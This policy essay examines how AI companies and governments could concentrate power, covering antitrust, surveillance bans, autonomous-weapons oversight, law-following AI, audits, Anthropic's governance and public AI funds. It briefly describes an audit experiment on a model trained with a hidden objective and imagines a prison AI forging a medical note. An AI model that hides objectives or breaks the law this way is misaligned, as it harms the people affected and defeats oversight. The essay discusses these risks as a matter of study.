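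In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a special law to create an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that many industries had used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. Engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected that defence. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wants the new guidelines to include clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

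Guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings and running joint tests. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But an agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing, and in the United States they can claim three times their losses. An agreement to slow down would therefore need an antitrust exemption or, better, a law that set the pace for every lab. Such a law would let elected officials, rather than the labs' executives, decide how fast is too fast. Even the subscribers who sued don't object to the companies asking for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

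### When the state protects the companies

Competition law works best against companies that shut out rivals without government help. If the US government banned Chinese models and gave one lab cheap electricity and first use of public land, it could help that lab more than any illegal contract would. American antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government. It also lets competitors lobby together for a law that keeps others out, as long as they are genuinely trying to get it passed.

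The EU has gone further than most jurisdictions in applying competition rules to governments. If a member state gives a company an unfair subsidy, the European Commission can order the state to recover the money. The Commission can also examine foreign subsidies when the companies that receive them buy European firms or bid for large public contracts. But it can't stop the US government from subsidising an AI lab at home, and the United States has no similar control over its own subsidies.

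An alliance between the White House and AI companies could also weaken enforcement without changing the law. The FTC used to have some independence from the president, but a Supreme Court decision made it as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is (Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*). A president who wanted to protect Halden could now press both agencies not to act against it.

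State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still bring a case, and a president can't order them to stop. In the first half of 2026, states took on two large media deals while federal enforcers settled several merger cases, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026*. But Congress could remove the legal basis for cases against AI companies by exempting them from both federal and state competition law.

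## What rules could restrain governments and their ties with AI companies?

Stopping a government from using AI against its own citizens takes rules about what governments may do with AI, how they may deal with the companies that make it, and what people inside those companies may do with it. Some of these rules already exist, though legislators wrote most of them for other purposes. Competition law can stop an AI company from shutting out its rivals, but it can't prevent this kind of abuse by a government.

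### Surveillance and propaganda

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would completely ban its use for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against a country's own people.

A ban on mass surveillance could add to the protection of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Amodei argues that the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the amendment, because people who talk in public have little legal claim to privacy. Until recently the recordings would have been almost useless, because there would have been too many to listen to. If they came to 10 million hours a day, listening to them in eight-hour shifts would take 1.25 million people, whereas the East German secret police had about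 90,000 employees. In 2023 OpenAI charged 36 cents to transcribe an hour of speech, so software could already have turned all of it into text for $3.6 million a day. AI could then connect the conversations and estimate how loyal each speaker was to the government.

Courts might close part of this gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of location records from a suspect's phone company. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that had filmed people's movements across the city from planes. In both cases the judges treated many small facts about a person, taken together, as more private than any one of them. But neither case was about speech or settled what the government may do with data it buys. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but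 the Senate never voted on it.

Amodei would support a new civil liberties law, or perhaps even a constitutional amendment. The idea also appeals to some people who oppose most AI regulation. Crews, at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, wants to ban the use of AI in warrantless surveillance sweeps.

The main drawback of a ban is that police would miss some criminals they could have caught. After a terrorist attack, politicians would face strong pressure to add exceptions. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already has several exceptions. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims, prevent attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. Even then, the police usually need approval from a court or independent authority first. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for national security, so an intelligence agency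 could run the kind of programme that Amodei fears.

Enforcement is also difficult. American courts usually enforce the Fourth Amendment by refusing to hear evidence that the police obtained illegally. This does little to deter a government that wants a list of its opponents but does not plan to put them on trial. An effective ban would probably need inspectors who could check what data each agency holds, and criminal penalties for officials who break it.

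Propaganda is harder to define, since a health agency must be able to encourage vaccination. Since 1951, American budget laws have barred federal agencies from spending money on propaganda that Congress hasn't authorised. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by spreading social media messages that hid its role. The GAO could report the violation but couldn't punish anyone.

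A similar rule could forbid the government from paying a company to have its assistant argue for a policy without telling users. But hidden persuasion had little effect in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The rule would not cover open argument, which is more effective and which a government could use through its own chatbot.

### Who may order autonomous weapons to fire

Amodei thinks democracies may need autonomous weapons for defence, so he doesn't propose a complete ban. He fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button", and suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to help oversee these weapons.

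In the United States the executive has mostly supervised itself. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons. But a later defence secretary could rewrite the directive, and Congress has begun to consider more durable rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee gave its approval that summer, though both houses must still pass a bill before it can become law. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of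 Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find important gaps in the protection of civilians.

A rule that keeps a human in charge of autonomous weapons would stop a machine from deciding alone to kill someone, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent concentration of power, because one general commanding a million drones would satisfy it. A law aimed at concentration would have to specify how many people must agree and which institutions they come from. For example, Congress could forbid the use of armed autonomous systems inside the country without a judge's approval, and require the systems' software to stay locked until the court enters its own key.

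A judge couldn't approve each shot at an incoming missile, so this check would have to cover deployments at home and exclude defence against foreign attack. It could still fail if the president declared an emergency and the judge gave in, or if the people who maintained the software removed the lock.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and because all 128 member states must agree, the decision left open whether the rules will be binding. Some observers want governments to negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties banning landmines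 in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined those treaties.

Even a binding agreement might do little to protect citizens from their own government. The convention covers armed conflict and by default excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so unless negotiators widened its scope, it wouldn't stop a government from sending armed drones against protesters. Amodei's suggestion to treat the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity would cover that case better, since a government can commit such crimes against its own people in peacetime.

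### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another way to restrain officials is to build limits into the AI that works for them. *Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive positions should be loyal to their users only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble.

A hypothetical prison case illustrates the danger of government AI systems that can break the law. A prisoner who needs daily medicine to protect his eyesight insults a guard. To make an example of him, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's eyes are permanently damaged. Under American law, the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the same note, he might get nothing. He couldn't sue the AI because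 it isn't a legal person. The medical staff wouldn't be liable because the AI had deceived them, and some states are immune from such lawsuits. A law-following AI would have refused to forge the note.

O'Keefe and colleagues would require government agencies to show that an AI agent reliably follows the law before giving it a sensitive job. They think the case for screening AI agents is as strong as the case for the rules that keep most people with serious criminal records out of the FBI and the armed forces. Courts could cancel orders issued by agents used in violation of this requirement, and Congress could require the government to run its agents only on chips that block uncertified agents. As of late 2026, this is still mostly a proposal, although AI companies already tell their agents to obey the law.

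The hardest question is who decides what the law means. An AI agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, without counting on a bribed judge or a pardon. But many of the rules that bind a president are unlikely ever to come before a court. The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Requiring agents to accept that interpretation could make an illegal order acceptable as soon as the president's lawyers approved it, while letting agents reject it would allow software to overrule an elected president.

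Giving the decision to judges also concentrates power, since one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear these cases first.

Developers would also have to settle questions that lawyers still argue about, such as whether an agent should follow a law's literal words or its purpose. Participants at the workshop described in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raised this question and noted that a developer's choice would apply automatically on a large scale. They also warned that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. They disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents, but few disputed that lawsuits would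 deter a government's AI agents less than they deter its human officials.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the technical objection that programmers can make ordinary software incapable of certain actions, but can't reduce the behaviour of a deep-learning model to fixed rules. This is a good reason to keep other safeguards, but not to prefer an agent that hasn't been trained to follow the law, since human officials also break the law sometimes. Unlike human officials, though, copies of one model might all make the same mistake on the same day.

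An AI agent that obeys the law can also do harm if the law is inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A police officer who overhears a conversation on a street corner does little damage. If no law forbade it, a law-following AI would listen to every such conversation and rank the speakers by loyalty. It also would not resist a ruling party that first changed the law to suit itself. To restrain a government, law-following AI therefore needs good legal limits on surveillance and courts that can strike down unconstitutional laws.

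Testing agents this thoroughly would slow the government's adoption of AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal. Crews would prefer that agencies use less AI. That would be safer in some respects, but citizens would lose whatever improvements AI could bring to public services.

### Keeping officials and companies apart

Ordinary rules against favouritism could also weaken a state-company alliance. US law generally requires federal agencies to let qualified companies compete for contracts, and a company that thinks it lost unfairly can challenge the award. Rivals have the money and motivation to do this, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on officials. But the Pentagon can avoid many of these rules through "other transaction" agreements, such as its $200 million deal with OpenAI in 2025. These agreements exist partly to attract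 companies that dislike government paperwork.

White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one AI supplier, but it doesn't cover national security systems, where dependence could be most dangerous. The council in the story about Apex AI had no second supplier. Having one costs more, and engineers have to make both systems work. An agency can also get around open competition by writing requirements that only its favourite company can meet.

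A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. It doesn't apply to the president or vice president, and the government can waive it for others. In 2025 the White House gave adviser David Sacks a waiver to work on AI policy while he still had some technology investments. Former senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year, but they can immediately join a company it regulates and advise colleagues who do the lobbying.

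Congress could bar senior AI regulators, for two years after leaving office, from taking any pay from the companies they supervised. Regulators who oversee Halden and expect their next job to be there would then have less incentive to go easy on the company. The ban would also make recruitment harder, because AI experts can already earn far more in industry, so the government might have to pay former regulators during the two years.

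These rules cover the finances of individual officials. They don't help when the government itself has a conflict of interest, as it does with its stake in Intel. Congress could reduce this conflict by making the government sell the shares or put them in a fund whose managers have no contact with regulators.

Requiring disclosure of political spending is one of the easier reforms to defend in an American court. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by companies but upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can give to a non-profit group that passes the money on without naming the donor. Congress could require groups to trace large donations to their original source.

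Disclosure lets voters react to political spending, though it doesn't stop anyone from spending. In 2026 the AI super PACs changed tactics because of public hostility, which would have been much weaker if nobody had known who was paying. Disclosure can't reveal what a donor and a legislator say to each other in private.

All these rules need someone independent to enforce them. After the Supreme Court's decision about the FTC, Congress can't easily create an AI regulator that the president doesn't control. It could instead have an office under its own control, such as the GAO, inspect AI companies and publish what it finds. The president can't dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. But the office couldn't impose a fine or stop a model's release, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

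Inspectors within the executive are easier to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in federal agencies, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

### Rules inside AI companies

Amodei writes that ordinary corporate governance, which mainly protects shareholders and prevents fraud, is unlikely to be enough for AI companies. The main abuses to prevent are hidden loyalties and the secret use of a powerful model by a few insiders.

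If a company publishes rules for how its models should behave, outsiders can test whether the models follow them. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI also publishes a specification of how its models should behave. But Anthropic's constitution covers only its main general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built for an army might need such rules most. A company could also publish one set of rules and secretly train a model to follow another.

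Audits could detect that. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, did not.

This is one experiment, and the researchers weren't trying as hard to hide the objective as someone plotting a coup would. But it suggests that auditors need access to the training data, which companies guard closely because rivals could learn a lot from it. 80,000 Hours considers audits and better internal security two of the more practical ways to stop people from training AI to advance their own interests. But auditors may be reluctant to report bad news about a company that pays them and can replace them.

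Logs would help detect misuse of models that a company hasn't released. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of compute "in unaccountable ways". At Halden, any job above a certain size could require approval from someone outside the requester's team. An outside organisation could keep a copy of the logs that the chief executive couldn't delete. A plotter might split a large job into many small ones, so the system would have to add up each person's use. Researchers would lose some time and privacy. Amodei also suggests that companies promise not to stockpile military hardware or use AI products to turn public opinion in their favour.

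Employees may notice problems that auditors miss. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It defines catastrophe largely by deaths and damage, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive might struggle to show that this was a catastrophic danger or a violation. Legislators could fix this by adding attempts to seize power to the list of dangers.

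Whistleblower protection will also become less useful if AI does more of the companies' work, because fewer people will see what the companies are doing. Oversight would then have to rely more on logs and audits.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with an unusual division of power, which Fortune described that month:

| Who | What they control | What limits them |
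|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of the board | Trustees can't directly hold company stock, and the trust's powers can change |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share | Their control ends if fewer than three remain in their holding company for 90 days |
| Other shareholders | The remaining votes | They lose to the founders even if they all agree |

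If a cloud company offered to buy Anthropic, either the directors chosen by the trust or the founders could probably stop the deal, because a merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The board could presumably replace Amodei as chief executive over the founders' objections, because appointing executives is normally the board's job, but he would still have his part in the founders' vote.

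If the company refuses a profitable Pentagon contract, ordinary shareholders who object can sell their shares or complain, but they can't elect a new majority of the board. This arrangement protects a refusal like the one in early 2026 from investors who would rather have the money, but it would equally protect a decision to build something much more harmful.

The structure reduces the role of personal profit. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their vote. But power inside the company would still rest with seven founders and a few trustees, and its customers, employees and the public would have no vote. The trust's powers have no end date, so it matters who can amend them. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend them without the trustees' consent. If that still holds and the founders' share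 counts towards that majority, changing the trust this way would require both the founders and other shareholders.

### Laws and promises

Companies can adopt promises faster than laws can be passed, and promises can go further, but the people who make them can usually take them back. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours.

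| | Who enforces it | Largest fine | An important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Military and national security uses |
| California's law | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer |
| The White House accord | Nobody | None | Companies can ignore it |
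| A company's own rules | Mostly the company | Usually none | The company can rewrite them |

If Halden had revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. California's largest fine for one violation would be $1 million, so Halden might care more about the bad publicity. California's law can penalise a company for failing to follow the safety framework it published. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but may also encourage companies to promise less.

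California's compute threshold already looks out of date. Anthropic calculates that most of its 2026 models fall below it, so if the state counts compute the same way, some of the law's duties may not apply to those models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of California's threshold.

Neither the EU's law nor California's is mainly about concentration of power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research showing that AI rules tend to focus on the later stages of a system's life, such as deployment and monitoring. Companies' duties under the EU law mostly begin when they put a model on the market, which could be too late if a company's leaders are already using an unreleased model to gain influence. California, however, requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

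Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object to both the European and American approaches because neither settles who authorised AI to make public decisions, such as who gets welfare. They would let representative local bodies, such as tenant councils and tribal governments, refuse to use an AI system in their own area. This would add many more checks on the use of AI, but people's rights might differ greatly depending on where they live.

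Mei and Broyde also argue that American companies follow European rules because they fear fines, like Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 over data transfers, and not because they agree with the rules. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats compliance as moral approval, but fear of fines may be enough to limit power. It lets Europe restrain an American company even when the US government would rather not. Europe has much less influence over how the US government uses that company's models.

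### Legislators chosen by lot

If AI money can influence elected politicians, some legislators could be chosen without elections. Carvalho proposes selecting a fraction of them, and some minor officials, at random from the population. Ancient Athens filled councils, juries and minor offices this way, and several countries still choose juries at random.

Carvalho distinguishes running government efficiently, which benefits everyone, from deciding whose interests come first when people disagree. Carvalho expects AI to supply much of the expertise that legislators need, but also to make the conflict between a small elite and everyone else much worse. Ordinary citizens chosen by lot as legislators might then guard the public interest better than skilled politicians who depend on the elite, even though they would probably have less expertise and voters couldn't punish them at the next election.

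The number of seats filled by lot matters a great deal. Suppose a parliament has 500 members, of whom 100 are citizens chosen by lot, and a law that favours AI companies needs 251 votes. If 60% of the elected members support the companies, the law has 240 votes and needs 11 more from the citizens. If 52% support them, it has 208 votes and needs 43 more. Citizens with a fifth of the seats could therefore block a narrow majority, but could block a large one only if nearly all of them voted against the law.

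Citizens chosen by lot don't need campaign donations, but a company could still offer them jobs after their term, and they might rely on its AI for advice. Countries have more experience giving such citizens an advisory role. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members selected to represent the population, recommended in 2017 that the country change its near-total ban on abortion, an issue politicians had long found difficult to address. Voters agreed in a referendum the following year. An assembly on government surveillance could propose limits that politicians would find awkward to ignore, though they could still reject them.

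### Why people with power might accept limits

Most of these rules need the consent of people who may be better off without them. A president may want better surveillance, a lab may want fewer audits, and elected politicians would have to give up seats to citizens chosen by lot. Carvalho expects AI companies to resist reform through lobbying, lawsuits and "cognitive capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. Congress has plenty of proposals to consider, as its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

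Uncertainty about who will hold power could make limits more attractive. Carvalho thinks countries should act before special interests become established and before people know whether they will win or lose from AI. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg made a similar argument about courts in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). Politicians who expect to lose office have reason to create strong courts because they may soon need protection from their successors. Republicans in 2026 had lost control of Congress and couldn't know who would win the presidency in 2028, so they had some reason to limit what the next president could do with AI. This incentive would disappear if one side believed that AI would keep it in power permanently.

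Scandals can also help Congress pass such rules. In the 1970s, after Watergate and the discovery that intelligence agencies had spied illegally on Americans, Congress created a special court for intelligence surveillance and inspectors general for many agencies. A president can veto such laws, but may find it politically harder to veto the annual defence bill, which is one reason to put limits on military AI in that bill. When Trump vetoed it in December 2020 over other matters, Congress overrode him.

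Some companies might want binding limits. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it lost work that OpenAI was ready to take within hours. A law against mass surveillance of Americans would have applied to whichever company got the contract, so Anthropic could have kept its principles without giving a competitor an advantage.

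## How could control of AI and its gains be shared?

Legal limits on governments and AI companies leave the models, the computers and the profits with the same owners. Some politicians and AI companies want to share the earnings from AI, or the decisions about it, with the public. A country can share one without the other. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil revenue, but the dividend gives them no say in where oil companies drill. German law lets workers in companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany choose half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top managers, but this doesn't entitle them to any of the profits.

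The main proposals for sharing AI within a country differ in the same way:

| Proposal | Who gets the money | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on AI | The state, and whoever it spends the money on | The companies, as before |
| A public fund that owns AI shares | Citizens or the state budget | The companies, with some influence for whoever votes the fund's shares |
| Public models and compute | Users, through a cheaper service | A public body, but only about its own systems |
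| Nationalisation | The state | Officials |

Proposals for sharing control of AI and its gains can be compared by asking whether each would give more people a say in decisions, whether people would keep the benefits of AI, and whether the next government could easily undo it.

### Taxes

Taxing AI would share its gains but not control of it. OpenAI suggested corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners in an April 2026 policy paper, according to The Decoder. The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* reports that Anthropic is exploring a "digital dividend", which would be payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed taxing the energy that data centres use, and others want to tax each token, but all of these are only proposals so far.

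The choice of tax affects competition. A tax on profits would spare new companies that aren't profitable yet, but at first it would also spare some of the big labs. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter, and even that profit looked fragile. A tax on tokens would raise money at once, but it would increase the prices of the cheapest models by the largest percentage. At Menlo's average prices for American businesses, a tax of 5 cents per million tokens would add about 7% to the price of a closed model and 38% to the price of an open one. The tax could therefore weaken the competition that holds down the leading labs' prices.

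A government that depends on AI taxes wants AI companies to earn more, though it has less reason than a shareholder to protect any one of them. The next government can also cut the tax, just as the US Congress cut the main corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in 2017.

Sam Altman has suggested a tax that would gradually share control as well as gains. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports his idea of taxing companies above a certain valuation at 2.5% to pay for a public fund. In his 2021 version, companies would pay the tax each year in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28.

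### A public fund that owns AI shares

By July 2026 Altman was discussing a quicker way to start such a fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that he had talked to the Trump administration about giving the government 5% of OpenAI, and wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. The talks were at an early stage, no other lab had said it would join, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

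Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much, with or without the companies' consent. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote those shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

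Suppose the public owns a smaller stake, 10%, in Halden, the invented AI company, which earns $40 billion a year in a country of 40 million people. If Halden paid out all its profit, the public would receive $4 billion, or $100 a person. In a country as large as the United States, that would be about $12 a person. But a growing company might well reinvest all its profit and pay shareholders nothing for years.

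The public's votes could matter more. Suppose each 1% of Halden's shares carries one vote, and the owners of 60 of the other 90 votes take part in a meeting. The public's 10 votes bring the total to 70, so a proposal needs 36 to pass. It needs 26 of the other 60 votes (43%) if the public fund supports it, and 36 (60%) if the fund opposes it. The fund would decide any contest in which the other shareholders were fairly evenly split. But if Halden's founders held 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's do on most matters, the public's 10% would not decide any vote. The public stake would also be a poor check if the government had promised to vote with the board, as it mostly has at Intel.

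Using the shares for income can also conflict with using them for control. Sanders' office correctly calculates that a 5% annual dividend on $7 trillion could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. But large AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise most of the money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its share of the votes would fall from 50% to 30% within ten years.

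While this arrangement lasted, half the votes would give real power to the same seven commissioners, who would be the largest voting bloc in every leading lab. They could make all the labs slow down together, whereas the labs say none of them can slow down alone. They could also make competing labs act like one company.

### How a public stake can tighten the alliance

Both kinds of fund would give the government a reason to want AI companies to do well. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in decisions about limiting the release of OpenAI's models. Six days before news of the talks came out, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the public had owned 5% of OpenAI and the delay had cut the company's value by a tenth, taxpayers would have lost about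 $4 billion on paper.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's fear of concentrated power but reject his proposed fund. They argue in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that a government with shares in Nvidia would push chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to get back more in favourable policies than they give up in stock. Zuckerman (2026) similarly suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Fortune describes a stake in such heavily loss-making companies as a disguised bailout.

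*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". A public owner with voting shares has more standing to demand answers from a company than a government that only collects taxes. How useful this is depends on who casts the votes and whether they are willing to challenge the company.

Norway's oil fund reduces the conflict of interest because it may invest only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. Norwegians have profited from Nvidia through the fund, and it gives their government no reason to regulate a domestic AI giant leniently. The state also owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, separately from the fund, and there the conflict is as bad as Schneier and Sanders say. Other small countries could copy the fund and share in the profits from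 AI, but they would gain hardly any control over it. The United States can't copy this approach, because most of the companies worth owning are American. It could still hold non-voting shares or spread a fund's investments across the whole economy. OpenAI's paper suggests investing in companies that use AI as well as those that make it, which would make the fund less dependent on any one lab.

Even if a fund is hard to abolish, politicians may still be able to cut its payments. Alaska's constitution has protected the capital of the state's fund since 1976. But in 2016 the governor vetoed half the money for the dividend, reducing it from an expected $2,050 or so per person to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. An American AI fund created by an ordinary law would lack even the constitutional protection that Alaska gives its fund's capital.

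### Public models and public compute

Schneier and Sanders would tax AI companies to raise money, and would build public AI to gain influence. They made the case for public AI in 2023 in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, published on Schneier on Security. A public body would develop and run its own models without seizing anyone's property, and private companies would have to match or beat those models to win customers.

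For the insurer that switched to Halden's model, a slightly worse rival cut Halden's maximum price by two-thirds. A public model could be that rival. In 2026, open-weight models from private companies already provide much of this competition, but most of the ones American businesses pay for are Chinese. A public model would therefore be much more valuable if Washington banned the Chinese models.

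In September 2025, public researchers in Switzerland released Apertus, a public AI model trained on a public supercomputer with data they were entitled to use. Schneier on Security praises its transparency but acknowledges that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. A 2023 essay put the cost of training a competitive model at upwards of $100 million, and AI companies now spend around a thousand times that on developing models each year. A public model is therefore likely to be good enough for a town hall or a school but some way behind the most advanced models.

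Sharing compute may be an easier place to start. Universities and small companies could then train or test models without a cloud company's permission. California's frontier AI law also set up a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The group's report is due by January 2027, but the legislature has not yet provided the money to build the cluster.

A public body that runs a chatbot could read what citizens ask it, and officials who allocate scarce computer time could favour their friends. Publishing the model's weights deals with the risk of snooping, because a clinic, for example, can then run the model on its own machines. It also makes the model hard for a hostile later government to destroy. If a new Swiss government closed the Apertus project, people who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

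### Nationalisation

Nationalisation would go furthest, because the state would own the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) argues that a few untrustworthy men own a weapon of mass destruction and are embedding it in the security state. He points to AI researchers who continue their work despite thinking it has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, so he thinks the public should take the companies without compensating their owners. He would do this through the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic.

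In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the free-market analyst Adam Thierer argues against government equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He counts these as "soft" nationalisation and thinks they share the main fault of the "hard" kind, which is that officials have to decide which firms and ideas deserve support. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, and that competing companies find out by trying them. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

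The power Ackerman relies on is weaker than he suggests. The act's authority to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress would have to pass a new law and provide a very large amount of money.

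Both men object to the merging of companies and the state, which Thierer calls state corporatism. But confiscation, which Ackerman hopes a resurgent left will carry out, would complete that merger. It would give the models to whoever was president at the time and to every later president. In 2026, they would have gone to a president who had tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to help with mass surveillance, and no company would have been left to refuse him. Thierer's position has the opposite weakness, because broad taxes and general rules might do little about a company that had become too important for any government to confront.

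Governments can also reverse nationalisation. France bought five large industrial groups and dozens of banks in 1982, and a new government started selling them four years later. Selling nationalised AI companies would return them to private owners, but the government might choose buyers it liked.

### AI that an ally can't switch off

The measures so far share AI within one country, which may not help people elsewhere. Carvalho warns that AI companies could stage the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to critical applications. Governments can also cut off access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a June 2026 US order to cut off all foreign nationals from the two models, with no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for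 everyone. The government lifted the order after 18 days, once the company had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

In an article summarised by the news agency IANS (*AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy*, 2026), Emanuele Rossi concludes that America's allies now have to worry about whether their access to AI is predictable. They increasingly rely on AI for their security, and Washington can withdraw that access on its own.

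Sovereign AI is the obvious protection, and Europe is trying to build some of the hardware for it. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The project has since grown, but it is still mostly at the planning stage. The chips would come largely from American designers, so the United States could refuse to sell the next generation. But it would be much harder for the United States to stop a French data centre from using chips it already had, especially to run open-weight models, so even partial independence would help.

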